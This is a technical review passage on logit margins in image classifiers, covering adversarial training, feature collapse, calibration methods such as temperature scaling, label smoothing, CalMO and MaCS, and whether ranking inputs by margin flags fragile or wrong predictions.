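Adversarial training changes which margin the network maximises. Consider a linear classifier with two classes and perturbations of Euclidean length up to $\varepsilon$. The worst perturbation points straight at the boundary, so the robust margin is

$$y\,(w \cdot x) - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$$

Dividing by $\lVert w\rVert$ gives the ordinary normalised margin minus $\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ is the same for every example and every choice of weights, subtracting it doesn't change the maximum-margin separator.

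If the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ applies to each coordinate separately, we subtract $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights from the margin before normalising, which can change the best direction. For a positive example at (1, 2/3), the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) have margins of 1 and 1.18 when divided by their Euclidean norms. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the robust margins, normalised the same way, are 0.50 and 0.47, so the sparser vector now has the larger margin.

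Yan Li and colleagues (2020) and Lv and Zhu (2022), both cited by Su and colleagues, showed that adversarial training converges to a solution that maximally separates the perturbed examples in some cases involving separable data or homogeneous networks. This matters for deep networks because a positive robust margin keeps the boundary at least $\varepsilon$ away from the clean example, which a positive margin on the clean example alone does not guarantee. In practice, the attack used in training may miss the worst perturbation, and the result covers only training examples.

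### Aligned clusters, and robustness without clusters

With adversarial training, Su and colleagues' networks reached 100% accuracy on both the clean and the perturbed training images. Both sets of features collapsed, though the perturbed features remained somewhat more scattered. On CIFAR-10, the angle between the clean and perturbed means of each class first grew, as clean accuracy rose and the attacks had more to disrupt, then shrank towards zero. By the end of training, the two sets of means formed the same simplex, and classifying training images by the nearest class mean was also robust.

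So a classifier can have clustered features and still be robust, if each perturbed image stays in the same cluster as its clean version. Standard training doesn't enforce this, because its loss includes only clean images.

A network can also be robust without tightly clustered features. TRADES, another method for training robust networks, minimizes cross-entropy on the clean image plus a penalty on the difference between the network's predicted probabilities for that image and a perturbed copy. In Su and colleagues' experiments, both terms fell to nearly zero, as in successful adversarial training. But by their measure of collapse, the features were about ten times as scattered as they were with that method, and the class means did not approach a simplex. The results were similar on CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset.

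| Training method | Clean training features | Perturbed training features |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Collapsed | Near the means of other classes |
| Adversarial | Collapsed | Collapsed at the same means |
| TRADES | Not collapsed | Not collapsed |

Adversarial training produced aligned clusters for the training images but not for new ones. Accuracy on perturbed test images was below 40%, and the features of these images did not form a simplex. Even the features of clean test images were further from collapse than in networks with standard training. A perfect arrangement of the training features, including those of perturbed images, is therefore weak evidence of robustness on new images.

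### Can a designed feature space provide robustness?

Researchers still hope that the right arrangement of features will bring robustness. *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives each class its own block of feature dimensions and penalises activity outside it. With 512 dimensions and ten classes, each block has 51 dimensions and two are left over. For an image of the third class, dimensions 103 to 153 are unpenalised, and the loss includes the average squared value of the other 461. The penalty takes very little extra computation and lets features vary within a block, so it does not collapse a class to a point.

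Samanta and colleagues support the method with a guarantee. Suppose that a clean feature $h$ lies entirely within the block of its class $y$, and that each class's weight vector lies in that class's block. Every rival's logit is then zero, and the prediction cannot change as long as the perturbation is shorter than

$$\tau = \min_{k \ne y} \frac{w_y \cdot h}{\lVert w_y - w_k\rVert}$$

This is called certified robustness, but the proof perturbs the feature, not the image. $\tau$ is the feature-space margin, written for the case where the rival logits are zero. Turning it into a guarantee for images would require dividing it by a Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor, and the penalty does not limit that constant.

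Like any distance in feature space, $\tau$ also depends on the scale of the features, which is arbitrary. If the last layer has no biases, doubling all the features doubles $\tau$ without changing any decisions, and the penalty stays at zero for features that lie within their blocks.

Samanta and colleagues also argue that separate blocks filter out noise. If random noise spreads equally over all the feature dimensions, then with 100 classes only about 1% of its energy falls in any one other class's block. But an adversarial perturbation does not spread equally. In Su and colleagues' standard networks, it moved features straight towards another class's mean, which in a CCAR network lies inside that class's block. Whether the penalty makes such a move harder depends on the feature extractor, which the noise argument doesn't cover.

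Samanta and colleagues report that CCAR clearly outperforms standard baselines when some training labels are wrong and when the inputs are corrupted. Neither result establishes adversarial robustness. Training with wrong labels tests what the network learns from bad data, not how it responds to a small change in an image. Corruption tests do change the images, but not in the direction that harms the network most. Su and colleagues' networks kept their clusters almost intact under Gaussian noise but still failed on every adversarial image.

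The CCAR researchers also report gains against adversarial attacks, which are the more relevant test. Pang and colleagues had reported gains too, even against attacks adapted to their loss, but independent researchers later circumvented it. CCAR's results would be more convincing if the gains held up against attacks that outside researchers designed specifically for it.

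## Do large margins make a classifier overconfident?

Large margins can make a classifier overconfident even on unperturbed images. The softmax turns a large margin into a probability close to 1 whether the prediction is right or wrong. If a network classifies every training image correctly, growing margins bring its confidence on those images closer to its accuracy on them, which is 100%. On new images, some predictions are wrong, so growing margins can push confidence well above accuracy.

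### Measuring calibration

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. Perfect calibration means that among all predictions with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 of them, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

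$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $b$.

Suppose a network classifies 100 images, which fall into two confidence bins. It classifies 60 images with confidence 0.95 and gets 54 right, an accuracy of 0.90. It classifies the other 40 with confidence 0.65 and gets 28 right, an accuracy of 0.70. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.05 in each bin, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. The network's overall confidence (0.83) and accuracy (0.82) differ by only 0.01, because it is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. These errors don't cancel in the ECE because it uses their absolute values.

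Errors within a bin can still cancel, and a low ECE does not make a classifier useful. A classifier that gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1 on every image has an ECE of zero. *Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) therefore relies mainly on accuracy and two scores that depend on each prediction, cross-entropy and the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome.

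### Why calibration can improve in training and worsen on new images

When a network classifies the whole training set correctly, every bin has an accuracy of 1, so ECE is 1 minus the average confidence, and larger margins always reduce it. On new images, ECE is lowest at a certain margin and rises beyond it. The table shows this for a two-class network that has the same predicted margin on every image and correctly classifies 100% of the training images and 80% of the test images.

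| Predicted margin | Confidence | Training ECE | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.198 |

As the margin grows further, the test ECE approaches the error rate, 0.2. For any network that is overconfident in every bin, the ECE cannot exceed the error rate, and equals it only when every prediction has a confidence of 1. Among such networks, a more accurate one therefore has a lower maximum ECE.

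### Overconfident networks, from 2017 to now

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that this no longer held. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network from the 1990s had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but far too confident.

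They varied one design choice at a time. ECE rose with depth, width and the addition of batch normalisation, which stabilises training by rescaling each layer's values. More weight decay lowered ECE, and calibration kept improving well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. They did not claim to have established causes, but the pattern fits the theory of margins. A larger network fits its training set more easily, and after that it can lower the loss only by becoming more confident. Weight decay limits how far the margins can grow.

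Within a single training run, accuracy also improved while calibration worsened. After a drop in the learning rate, the ResNet's test error on CIFAR-100 fell from 29% to 27%, but its test loss rose. Stopping training earlier would have given better probabilities but more classification errors.

Guo and colleagues recommended a very simple correction called temperature scaling. It divides all the logits of a trained network by one number $T$ before the softmax:

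$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Practitioners choose the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out images. Dividing the logits by $T$ also divides every margin by $T$, and it doesn't change any prediction. In the example above, a network with a margin of 6 needs a temperature of 6/1.39, or about 4.3. Real networks can need similar values. In *The Devil is in the Margin*, Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021) found that two ResNets trained with cross-entropy had a best temperature of 3.9 on CIFAR-10, but only 1.1 and 1.2 on Tiny-ImageNet.

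In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the most recent image classifiers of the time were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions. These models' calibration also deteriorated less with size and with changes in the data. Neither size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the difference, so the researchers concluded that architecture matters a great deal.

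But recent architectures can still be poorly calibrated. In *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, Khazem (2026) fine-tuned ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network from 2022, on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy. Its error rate was 24.5% and its ECE was 0.193, about four-fifths of the maximum for an overconfident network with that error rate.

The training recipe can matter as much as the architecture. Khazem trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy and measured an ECE of 0.246 at 63% accuracy. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers*, measured 0.094 at 80% accuracy with the same architecture, dataset and loss. Much calibration research still uses small datasets and older networks like these, so its figures are weak evidence about today's largest classifiers.

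### A bound based on the worst margins

Morosini and colleagues link calibration to margins through a single quantity, an average over robust margins:

$$Q = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-m_\varepsilon(x,y)}\big]$$

A margin of 5 contributes 0.007 to this average, a margin of 0 contributes 1 and a margin of −5 contributes 148. The worst examples therefore dominate. For any network and any data with $K$ classes, they prove that

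$$\text{ECE} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[1 - p_y] \;\le\; (K-1)\,\mathbb{E}[e^{-m}] \;\le\; (K-1)\,Q$$

The first step compares confidence with the outcome, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The difference is $1 - p_y$ when the prediction is correct, and otherwise it is the confidence in the wrong class, which is at most $1 - p_y$ because the probabilities add up to 1. Averaging within bins can only cancel some of these differences. The second step holds because each of the $K-1$ rival classes contributes at most $e^{-m}$ to the sum inside the loss. The third holds because a robust margin is never larger than the margin on the unperturbed input.

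On test data this bound is usually too loose to be informative. Every misclassified example has a margin of zero or less, so it contributes at least 1 to $Q$. With ten classes and 80% accuracy, $Q$ is at least 0.2 and the bound is at least 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, although ECE cannot exceed 1. The bound can be below 1 only if the error rate is below $1/(K-1)$, which is 11% for ten classes and 0.1% for a thousand. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can exceed 1 and do not claim it is tight.

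A lower $Q$ does not always mean better calibration either. For the two-class network from the table, ignoring perturbations, the bound is $0.8e^{-M} + 0.2e^{M}$ at a predicted margin of $M$. The bound equals 1.0 at $M = 1.39$, where the network is perfectly calibrated. Minimising $Q$ would give a bound of 0.8 at $M = 0.69$, but the network would then be underconfident, with a confidence of only 0.67 and an ECE of 0.13.

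The bound is much more useful on a fully fitted training set, where it also works in the other direction:

$$\frac{Q_{\text{train}}}{K} \le \text{ECE} \le (K-1)\,Q_{\text{train}}$$

Here $Q_{\text{train}}$ uses margins on the unperturbed training examples. With ten classes and a margin of 10 on every example, the training ECE must lie between 0.000005 and 0.0004, and it must approach zero as the margins grow.

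### Curvature and the two kinds of margin

The same average limits the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. Morosini and colleagues use a standard approximation, the Gauss–Newton matrix:

$$H = \mathbb{E}\big[J^\top(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top)J\big]$$

where $J$ contains the rates at which the logits change with the weights. If the norm of $J$ never exceeds $C$, the largest eigenvalue of $H$ is at most $2C^2(K-1)Q$.

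The matrix in the middle depends on the predicted probabilities but not on the label, so it shrinks as the top probability approaches 1, whether the prediction is right or wrong. In a two-class network, its largest eigenvalue falls from 0.09 to 0.005 when the predicted margin grows from 3 to 6. Morosini and colleagues therefore also give a version of the curvature bound that uses the predicted margin instead of the true margin. This version is tighter when a network is confidently wrong.

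On a fitted training set, the true and predicted margins are equal, so calibration error and curvature shrink together as the margins grow. On a misclassified test image, the true margin falls as the predicted margin grows. The image's term in the curvature bound then shrinks, while the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class. Such images affect $Q$ far more than they affect the ECE. If one test image in a thousand has a true margin of −6, it adds 0.4 to $Q$ and, with ten classes, 3.6 to the bound on ECE, but it can change the ECE itself by only about 0.001.

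### Does the optimiser matter?

Morosini and colleagues used a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units on CIFAR-10 so that they could measure curvature often enough. Training ECE and curvature both started low, rose to a peak and then declined. Their correlation over a run ranged from 0.63 with Muon to 0.92 with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours regions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Two curves that rise and fall at similar times will correlate strongly whatever the cause, and the two-sided bound explains only the final decline.

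Morosini and colleagues then asked whether flatter regions produce better calibration. SAM kept curvature lower than ordinary gradient descent did, but its training ECE peaked about as high. Muon, which evens out the size of an update across directions, had a lower peak and a faster decline. So did BulkSGD, which removes the directions of highest curvature from each step, although its training was unstable and its curvature sometimes reached the thousands. They conclude that avoiding steep directions during training matters more for training calibration than ending in a flat region.

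This conclusion does not hold for new images. Muon's training ECE fell almost to zero while its test ECE stayed high, and the correlation between its test ECE and curvature was slightly negative. In a separate comparison using a deeper network (ResNet-20), SAM had by far the lowest test ECE of the four optimisers.

### CalMO

Morosini and colleagues propose a loss called CalMO, short for "calibration with margin objective", to enlarge robust margins rather than margins in general. It adds two terms to cross-entropy:

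$$\ell = \ell_{\text{CE}} + 0.5\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + 0.01\,\lVert\nabla_x m(x,y)\rVert^2$$

The first is the TRADES penalty on the difference between predictions for an image and for an adversarial copy, here with each colour value changed by up to 8/255. The second penalises margins that change quickly with the input, since a robust margin is at least the ordinary margin minus $\varepsilon$ times the margin's local Lipschitz constant. The idea is that a large margin at a training image helps with new images only if it stays large around that image.

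The table gives the test ECE for ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with four optimisers, and includes two other losses. Label smoothing sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1. Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by a power of $1 - p_y$, so that examples with a high correct-class probability $p_y$ count for less.

| Optimiser | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss | CalMO |
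|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.081 | 0.082 | 0.029 | 0.056 |
| AdamW | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.042 | 0.045 |
| Muon | 0.065 | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| SAM | 0.020 | 0.067 | 0.089 | 0.017 |

CalMO had lower calibration error than cross-entropy with every optimiser, although the difference with SAM was smaller than the variation between runs. Its accuracy was also 0.2 to 4.9 points higher. The clearest improvement in calibration was with Muon, where calibration error fell from 0.065 to 0.019. Accuracy rose by only 1.4 points there, so fewer misclassifications can't explain much of the improvement. With SGD they may explain a good part of it, because the misclassification rate fell from 24.8% to 19.9%.

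Focal loss did better than CalMO with SGD and AdamW. CalMO's smoothness term alone had a slightly lower ECE than both terms together with SGD and SAM, as did its adversarial term alone with AdamW. The combination was clearly better than either term alone only with Muon. Morosini and colleagues take this as support for their view that Muon produces very large training margins that collapse under small perturbations. But with plain cross-entropy, SGD had a higher test ECE than Muon, so Muon's margins did not make it unusually overconfident in this experiment.

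The study is small. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, about 28 passes through the training images, and accuracy was between 75% and 86%, whereas Hu and colleagues reached 95% on the same dataset with a ResNet-18. Morosini and colleagues fixed the weights of CalMO's two terms in advance instead of tuning them, so the results may understate what it can do. They also did not compare CalMO with temperature scaling, which needs no adversarial attacks during training.

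### Losses that limit the margin

Label smoothing replaces the usual target, a probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, with a mixture. The correct class gets $1 - \alpha + \alpha/K$ and every other class gets $\alpha/K$. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal these targets, which requires every rival's logit to trail the correct one by

$$\log\Big(1 + \frac{K(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\Big)$$

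With $\alpha = 0.05$, this gap is 5.25 for ten classes and 9.85 for a thousand. Both correspond to a confidence of about 0.95. A larger gap raises the loss, so minimizing the loss no longer makes the margin grow without limit.

The target is the same for easy and hard images, and no single $\alpha$ suits every dataset or optimiser. A network that met the ten-class target on every training image would have a training ECE of 0.045. On Tiny-ImageNet, Liu and colleagues measured a test ECE of 0.037 without smoothing and 0.032 with $\alpha = 0.05$, but 0.065 with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.18 with $\alpha = 0.3$. Accuracy stayed between 65% and 66%, so the extra smoothing probably pushed confidence below accuracy. The rise from 0.020 to 0.067 with SAM in the CalMO experiments may have the same cause.

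Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the form of the penalty. Label smoothing is equivalent to cross-entropy plus a multiple of the divergence between a uniform distribution and the predicted probabilities. That divergence always lies between the average gap below the top logit and the same average minus $\log K$. Minimising it therefore pulls all the logits together, even on examples whose gaps are already small. Their alternative, margin-based label smoothing, penalises only gaps above a threshold $\mu$:

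$$\ell = \ell_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_k \max\big(0,\; \max_j z_j - z_k - \mu\big)$$

With logits (9, 1, 4) and $\mu = 6$, the gaps are 8 and 5, so only the first adds to the penalty. The penalty acts almost as a hard cap on the gaps because, at $\lambda = 0.1$, once a gap reaches 6, lowering the other class's logit by one more unit adds 0.1 to the penalty and reduces cross-entropy by less than 0.0025.

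Liu and colleagues chose a threshold of 6 or 10, depending on the dataset. The test ECE of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 was 0.059 with cross-entropy, 0.028 with label smoothing and 0.012 with the margin-based version, at similar accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet the figures were 0.037, 0.032 and 0.016. The overall advantage over ordinary label smoothing disappeared at a threshold of 20, where the ECE was about 0.03 on both datasets.

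Logit normalisation sets a cap by construction. During training, it divides the logit vector by its own length and by a constant $\tau$ before the softmax. Doubling the last layer then has no effect on the loss, and the margin can never exceed

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{K}{K-1}}$$

With ten classes and $\tau = 0.2$, this gap is 5.27, almost the same as label smoothing's target at $\alpha = 0.05$. The network can lower its loss only by changing the logit vector's direction, not its length. Training places no limit on the raw length, so anyone who drops the normalisation at test time has to set the scale of the logits in some other way.

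Squared error also holds the margin at a finite value, but the resulting confidence depends on how one converts outputs into probabilities. Morosini and colleagues point out that with ten classes the softmax turns the usual target margin of 1 into a confidence of only 0.23. Hu and colleagues instead give each class $k$ a target vector $v_k$, with the $K$ vectors in a simplex arrangement, and convert an output $f$ with the formula

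$$p_k = \frac{(K-1)\, f \cdot v_k + 1}{K}$$

A perfect fit then has a confidence of 1. The measured test ECE was 0.010 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.028 for cross-entropy, and 0.068 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.094 for cross-entropy.

### A loss that sets a minimum margin

Khazem's method, called MaCS, seems to do the opposite, because it penalises margins that are too small:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{CE}} + 0.1\,\max(0,\, 1 - m)^2 + 0.5\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde x)\big)$$

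The last term is a consistency penalty on the difference between predictions for an image and for a copy $\tilde x$ with mild noise and blur. With a ResNet-50, MaCS reduced test ECE from 0.091 to 0.025 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.246 to 0.031 on CIFAR-100. Label smoothing also reached 0.031 on CIFAR-100, but its accuracy was 65%, compared with 69% for MaCS.

The consistency term probably accounts for more of the improvement than the minimum margin does. When Khazem tested the terms separately with ConvNeXt-Tiny on CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 0.193 to 0.165 with the margin term alone, to 0.143 with the consistency term alone and to 0.126 with both. Khazem also reports that MaCS raised the average margin from 2.31 to 3.64 while the logit vectors became only about 5% longer. But the paper gives the same two margins for ResNet-50 in one place and for ConvNeXt-Tiny in another, so at least one of these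 reports may be a mistake.

A network can satisfy both a minimum margin of 1 and a cap of 6 or 10 by keeping every training margin between them. The minimum affects hard examples, and only until their margin reaches 1. With ten classes, a margin of 1 corresponds to a correct-class probability between 0.23 and 0.73, so the minimum does not require much confidence. The cap affects easy examples, which cross-entropy would otherwise keep pushing further from the boundary.

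Large margins can make a classifier overconfident when the label is uncertain. If an input belongs to the first of two classes 60% of the time, the best logit margin is only 0.41, so requiring a margin of at least 1 encourages too much certainty.

### Is temperature scaling enough?

The next table compares test ECE before and after temperature scaling. CUB covers 200 bird species, and 20 Newsgroups contains texts in 20 categories. The CUB and 20 Newsgroups figures come from Liu and colleagues, and the CIFAR-100 figures come from Khazem.

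| Dataset | Training loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Cross-entropy | 0.068 | 0.020 |
| CUB | Label smoothing | 0.052 | 0.031 |
| CUB | Margin-based label smoothing | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Cross-entropy | 0.228 | 0.030 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Label smoothing | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Margin-based label smoothing | 0.054 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 0.246 | 0.034 |
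| CIFAR-100 | Label smoothing | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-100 | MaCS | 0.031 | 0.027 |

Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a single constant, removes most of cross-entropy's overconfidence. On CIFAR-100, the ECE of cross-entropy is 0.21 higher than MaCS's before scaling and less than 0.01 higher afterwards. On CUB and 20 Newsgroups, cross-entropy with temperature scaling is better calibrated than label smoothing with or without it. Margin-based label smoothing and MaCS are still slightly better calibrated than scaled cross-entropy, though on CIFAR-100 the differences are about as small as the variation between runs.

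One classifier can stay better calibrated than another after temperature scaling because a single temperature cannot correct margins that are off by different factors. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 6 on inputs that it gets right 99% of the time and a margin of 3 on inputs that it gets right 60% of the time. Matching confidence to accuracy requires a temperature of 1.3 for the first group and 7.4 for the second.

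The methods also differ in the data and computation they need. Temperature scaling requires held-out data but almost no computation, whereas MaCS roughly doubles the training time. Margin-based label smoothing adds little computation, but Liu and colleagues usually used held-out data to choose its threshold. They also cite evidence that temperature scaling works poorly when new data differ from the data used to fit it, and say that their own method had not been studied well in that situation.

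Kalampalikis and colleagues try to avoid a separate calibration step after training by learning the temperature along with the network, on the same batches but with a lower learning rate. They can also apply the lower rate to the existing last layer instead, which adds no parameters. With ResNet-101 networks on three image datasets, learning a correction during training generally worked as well as or better than fitting the corresponding one afterwards. One exception was a more flexible correction that multiplies the logits by a full matrix, which did better on CIFAR-10 when fitted after training on held-out data.

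Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same number, so it doesn't change the order of inputs by predicted margin. This is another advantage for catching a classifier's mistakes, because label smoothing can make errors harder to pick out. Label smoothing can also make the features less useful for other tasks.

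## Does ranking inputs by margin show which predictions will fail?

Ranking inputs by logit margin often shows which predictions will fail, but how well it works depends on the kind of failure and how the network was trained. In most adversarially trained networks, the predictions with the smallest margins are the easiest to change with a small perturbation. Small margins also identify many wrong predictions, though less reliably in networks trained with label smoothing.

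Ranking inputs by margin depends only on the order of the margins, so temperature scaling, which rescales every margin by the same factor, doesn't change the ranking. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. A network that is right on 80% of images is perfectly calibrated if it gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8, but those equal confidences can't show which predictions will fail.

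With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change the order of inputs by confidence, but not by margin. Suppose one image has the logits (6, 0, 0) and another has (5, 0, −20). Their confidences are 0.995 and 0.993, so the first ranks higher. At a temperature of 2, the confidences become 0.909 and 0.924, and the second ranks higher. This happens because the first image has two rival classes that gain probability and the second has only one. The margins fall from 6 and 5 to 3 and 2.5, so their order stays the same.

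In practice, temperature scaling makes little difference to how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. A common measure of this ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested four pretrained convolutional networks with new last layers on four image datasets. Temperature scaling changed the average AUROC of confidence by no more than 0.001 on any of them.

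### Fragile predictions and wrong predictions

A prediction is fragile if a small perturbation would change it, whether or not it is correct. Wrong predictions can be stable, since an image may lie deep inside the region of the wrong class. On a dataset of retinal scans, Kalita and Singh's four networks were only 62% to 65% accurate, yet their predictions stayed the same under 91% to 93% of mild changes such as slight blur or noise. (One of the six changes, a two-degree rotation, had no effect on these small images, which makes the predictions look slightly more stable than they were.) A score that finds fragile predictions may therefore miss wrong ones.

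### Margin consistency

In the definition of Ngnawé and colleagues, a network is margin-consistent if the two margins put every pair of inputs in the same order:

$$d_{\text{in}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{in}}(x_2) \iff \hat m(x_1) \le \hat m(x_2)$$

They prove that a threshold on the logit margin can separate fragile inputs from robust ones at every perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ if and only if the network is margin-consistent. For a finite set of inputs, the logit margin of the fragile input with the largest input margin works as the threshold. In a margin-consistent network, every other fragile input has a logit margin no larger than this, and every robust input has a larger one.

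If logit margins put even one pair of inputs in the opposite order from their input margins, then at some perturbation limit no logit-margin threshold can separate the fragile inputs from the rest. Suppose input A has an input margin of 2/255 and a logit margin of 3, while input B has an input margin of 10/255 and a logit margin of 1. At a limit of 8/255, only A is fragile, but any threshold high enough to flag A also flags B.

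A Lipschitz bound does not imply margin consistency. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the logit margin can be at most $\sqrt2$ times the input margin. An input at distance 1 from the boundary can have a logit margin of 1.2 while one at distance 3 has a logit margin of only 0.5, if the network is nearly flat around the second. Both satisfy the bound, but their logit margins rank them in the wrong order. Since an input close to the boundary can't have a large logit margin, a threshold based on the bound catches every fragile input, but it can also flag robust inputs that have small logit margins.

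Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the feature extractor preserves distances up to a constant factor, at least in directions that lead straight to the boundary. As this hypothesis predicts, they found that the distance between an image's features and those of its nearest adversarial copy correlated with both margins, but this doesn't establish that distance preservation causes margin consistency.

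### How closely do the two orders agree?

No real network is perfectly consistent, so Ngnawé and colleagues measured the agreement between the two margins with Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of pairs of inputs that have the same order under both margins, minus the share that have opposite orders. A correlation of 0.75 means that 87.5% of pairs have the same order under both.

All the networks had some form of robust training, and most came from RobustBench, a public collection. In the table, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen fragile image has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one. The last column gives the share of robust images that a margin threshold wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the fragile ones.

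| Dataset and perturbation limit | Networks | Kendall correlation | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 17 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 13% to 33% |
| The same, two exceptions | 2 | 0.28 and 0.43 | 0.67 and 0.83 | 83% and 83% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 12% to 30% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 10 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.96 to 0.99 | 6% to 22% |
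| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 5 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.91 to 0.96 | 25% to 36% |

The ranking also works on ImageNet, though that test used only 1,000 images, and the only vision transformer had the lowest correlation. Consistency doesn't depend on how robust a network is overall. One CIFAR-100 network had a correlation of 0.83 even though it was only 19% accurate under attack.

Measuring robustness also takes less computation when a network is consistent. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 test images to find the logit margin that best matched the perturbation limit of 8/255, then counted how many of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified with a larger margin. For most networks, this estimate was close to the accuracy under a full attack on every image.

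These results provide little evidence about networks with standard training. Almost every image is fragile for such a network at the usual perturbation limits, so there are hardly any robust images to separate from the rest. Complete neural collapse could also destroy margin consistency by erasing the small differences between features that carry information about distance.

### The two exceptions

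The network with a correlation of 0.43 came from Xu and colleagues' dynamics-aware training. The source of the network with a correlation of 0.28 is less clear. The paper's main results table lists it under Wu and colleagues, who developed a different method, but the text and a later table attribute it to Ding and colleagues' max-margin adversarial training (MMA). The main table is probably wrong, because the network's label, DI0, also suggests Ding. If so, both exceptions come from methods that enlarge input margins directly.

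That kind of training doesn't always make the ranking unreliable. A network labelled DI02, apparently trained with MMA against Euclidean perturbations, had a correlation of 0.66 and an AUROC of 0.96. Unequal spacing between the last layer's weight vectors explains little of the problem, because replacing the logit margin with the exact feature-space margin raised the two low correlations only to 0.32 and 0.45.

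An image's features contained more information about its input margin than its logit margin did. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network of five fully connected layers to predict the input margin from the features. They trained it on attack-based estimates of the margin for 5,000 training images, and they call its output a pseudo-margin.

| Network | Score | Kendall correlation | AUROC | False alarms |
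|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | Logit margin | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| MMA | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.88 | 51% |
| Dynamics-aware | Logit margin | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| Dynamics-aware | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.94 | 33% |

Both correlations are still below those of the other 17 CIFAR-10 networks, which need no extra training. But the attacks only have to be run once, and after that the pseudo-margin takes hardly more computation than a forward pass.

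### Inputs that an attacker has already changed

Margin consistency describes ordinary test images, and Ngnawé and colleagues leave specially crafted ones to future research. They did find tiny logit margins in the adversarial images they produced when estimating margins. For one CIFAR-10 network, 99% of these were below 0.06, while the threshold for flagging an image as fragile was 11. But their attack looks for the nearest point across the boundary, where margins are bound to be small, and a real attacker can push an image further across, where margins can be larger.

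Kalita and Singh attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks that had standard training. They changed each colour value by up to 2/255 to raise the loss as much as possible. When they used confidence to tell clean images from attacked ones, the AUROC was 0.37. Because this is below 0.5, the attacked images tended to have higher confidence than the clean ones.

A Lipschitz constant limits how far an attacker can go. The margins of two inputs with different predictions can add up to at most $\sqrt2 L$ times the distance between them, so after a successful perturbation of length $\varepsilon$

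$$\hat m(x_{\text{adv}}) \le \sqrt2\,L\varepsilon - \hat m(x)$$

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to reject adversarial inputs. The clean margin is unknown, so the method rejects every input with a margin below $\sqrt2 L\varepsilon$. On a 1-Lipschitz CIFAR-10 network, this is guaranteed to catch every successful attack within the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$, but it also rejected 31.5% of clean images at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and 95% at $\varepsilon = 1$.

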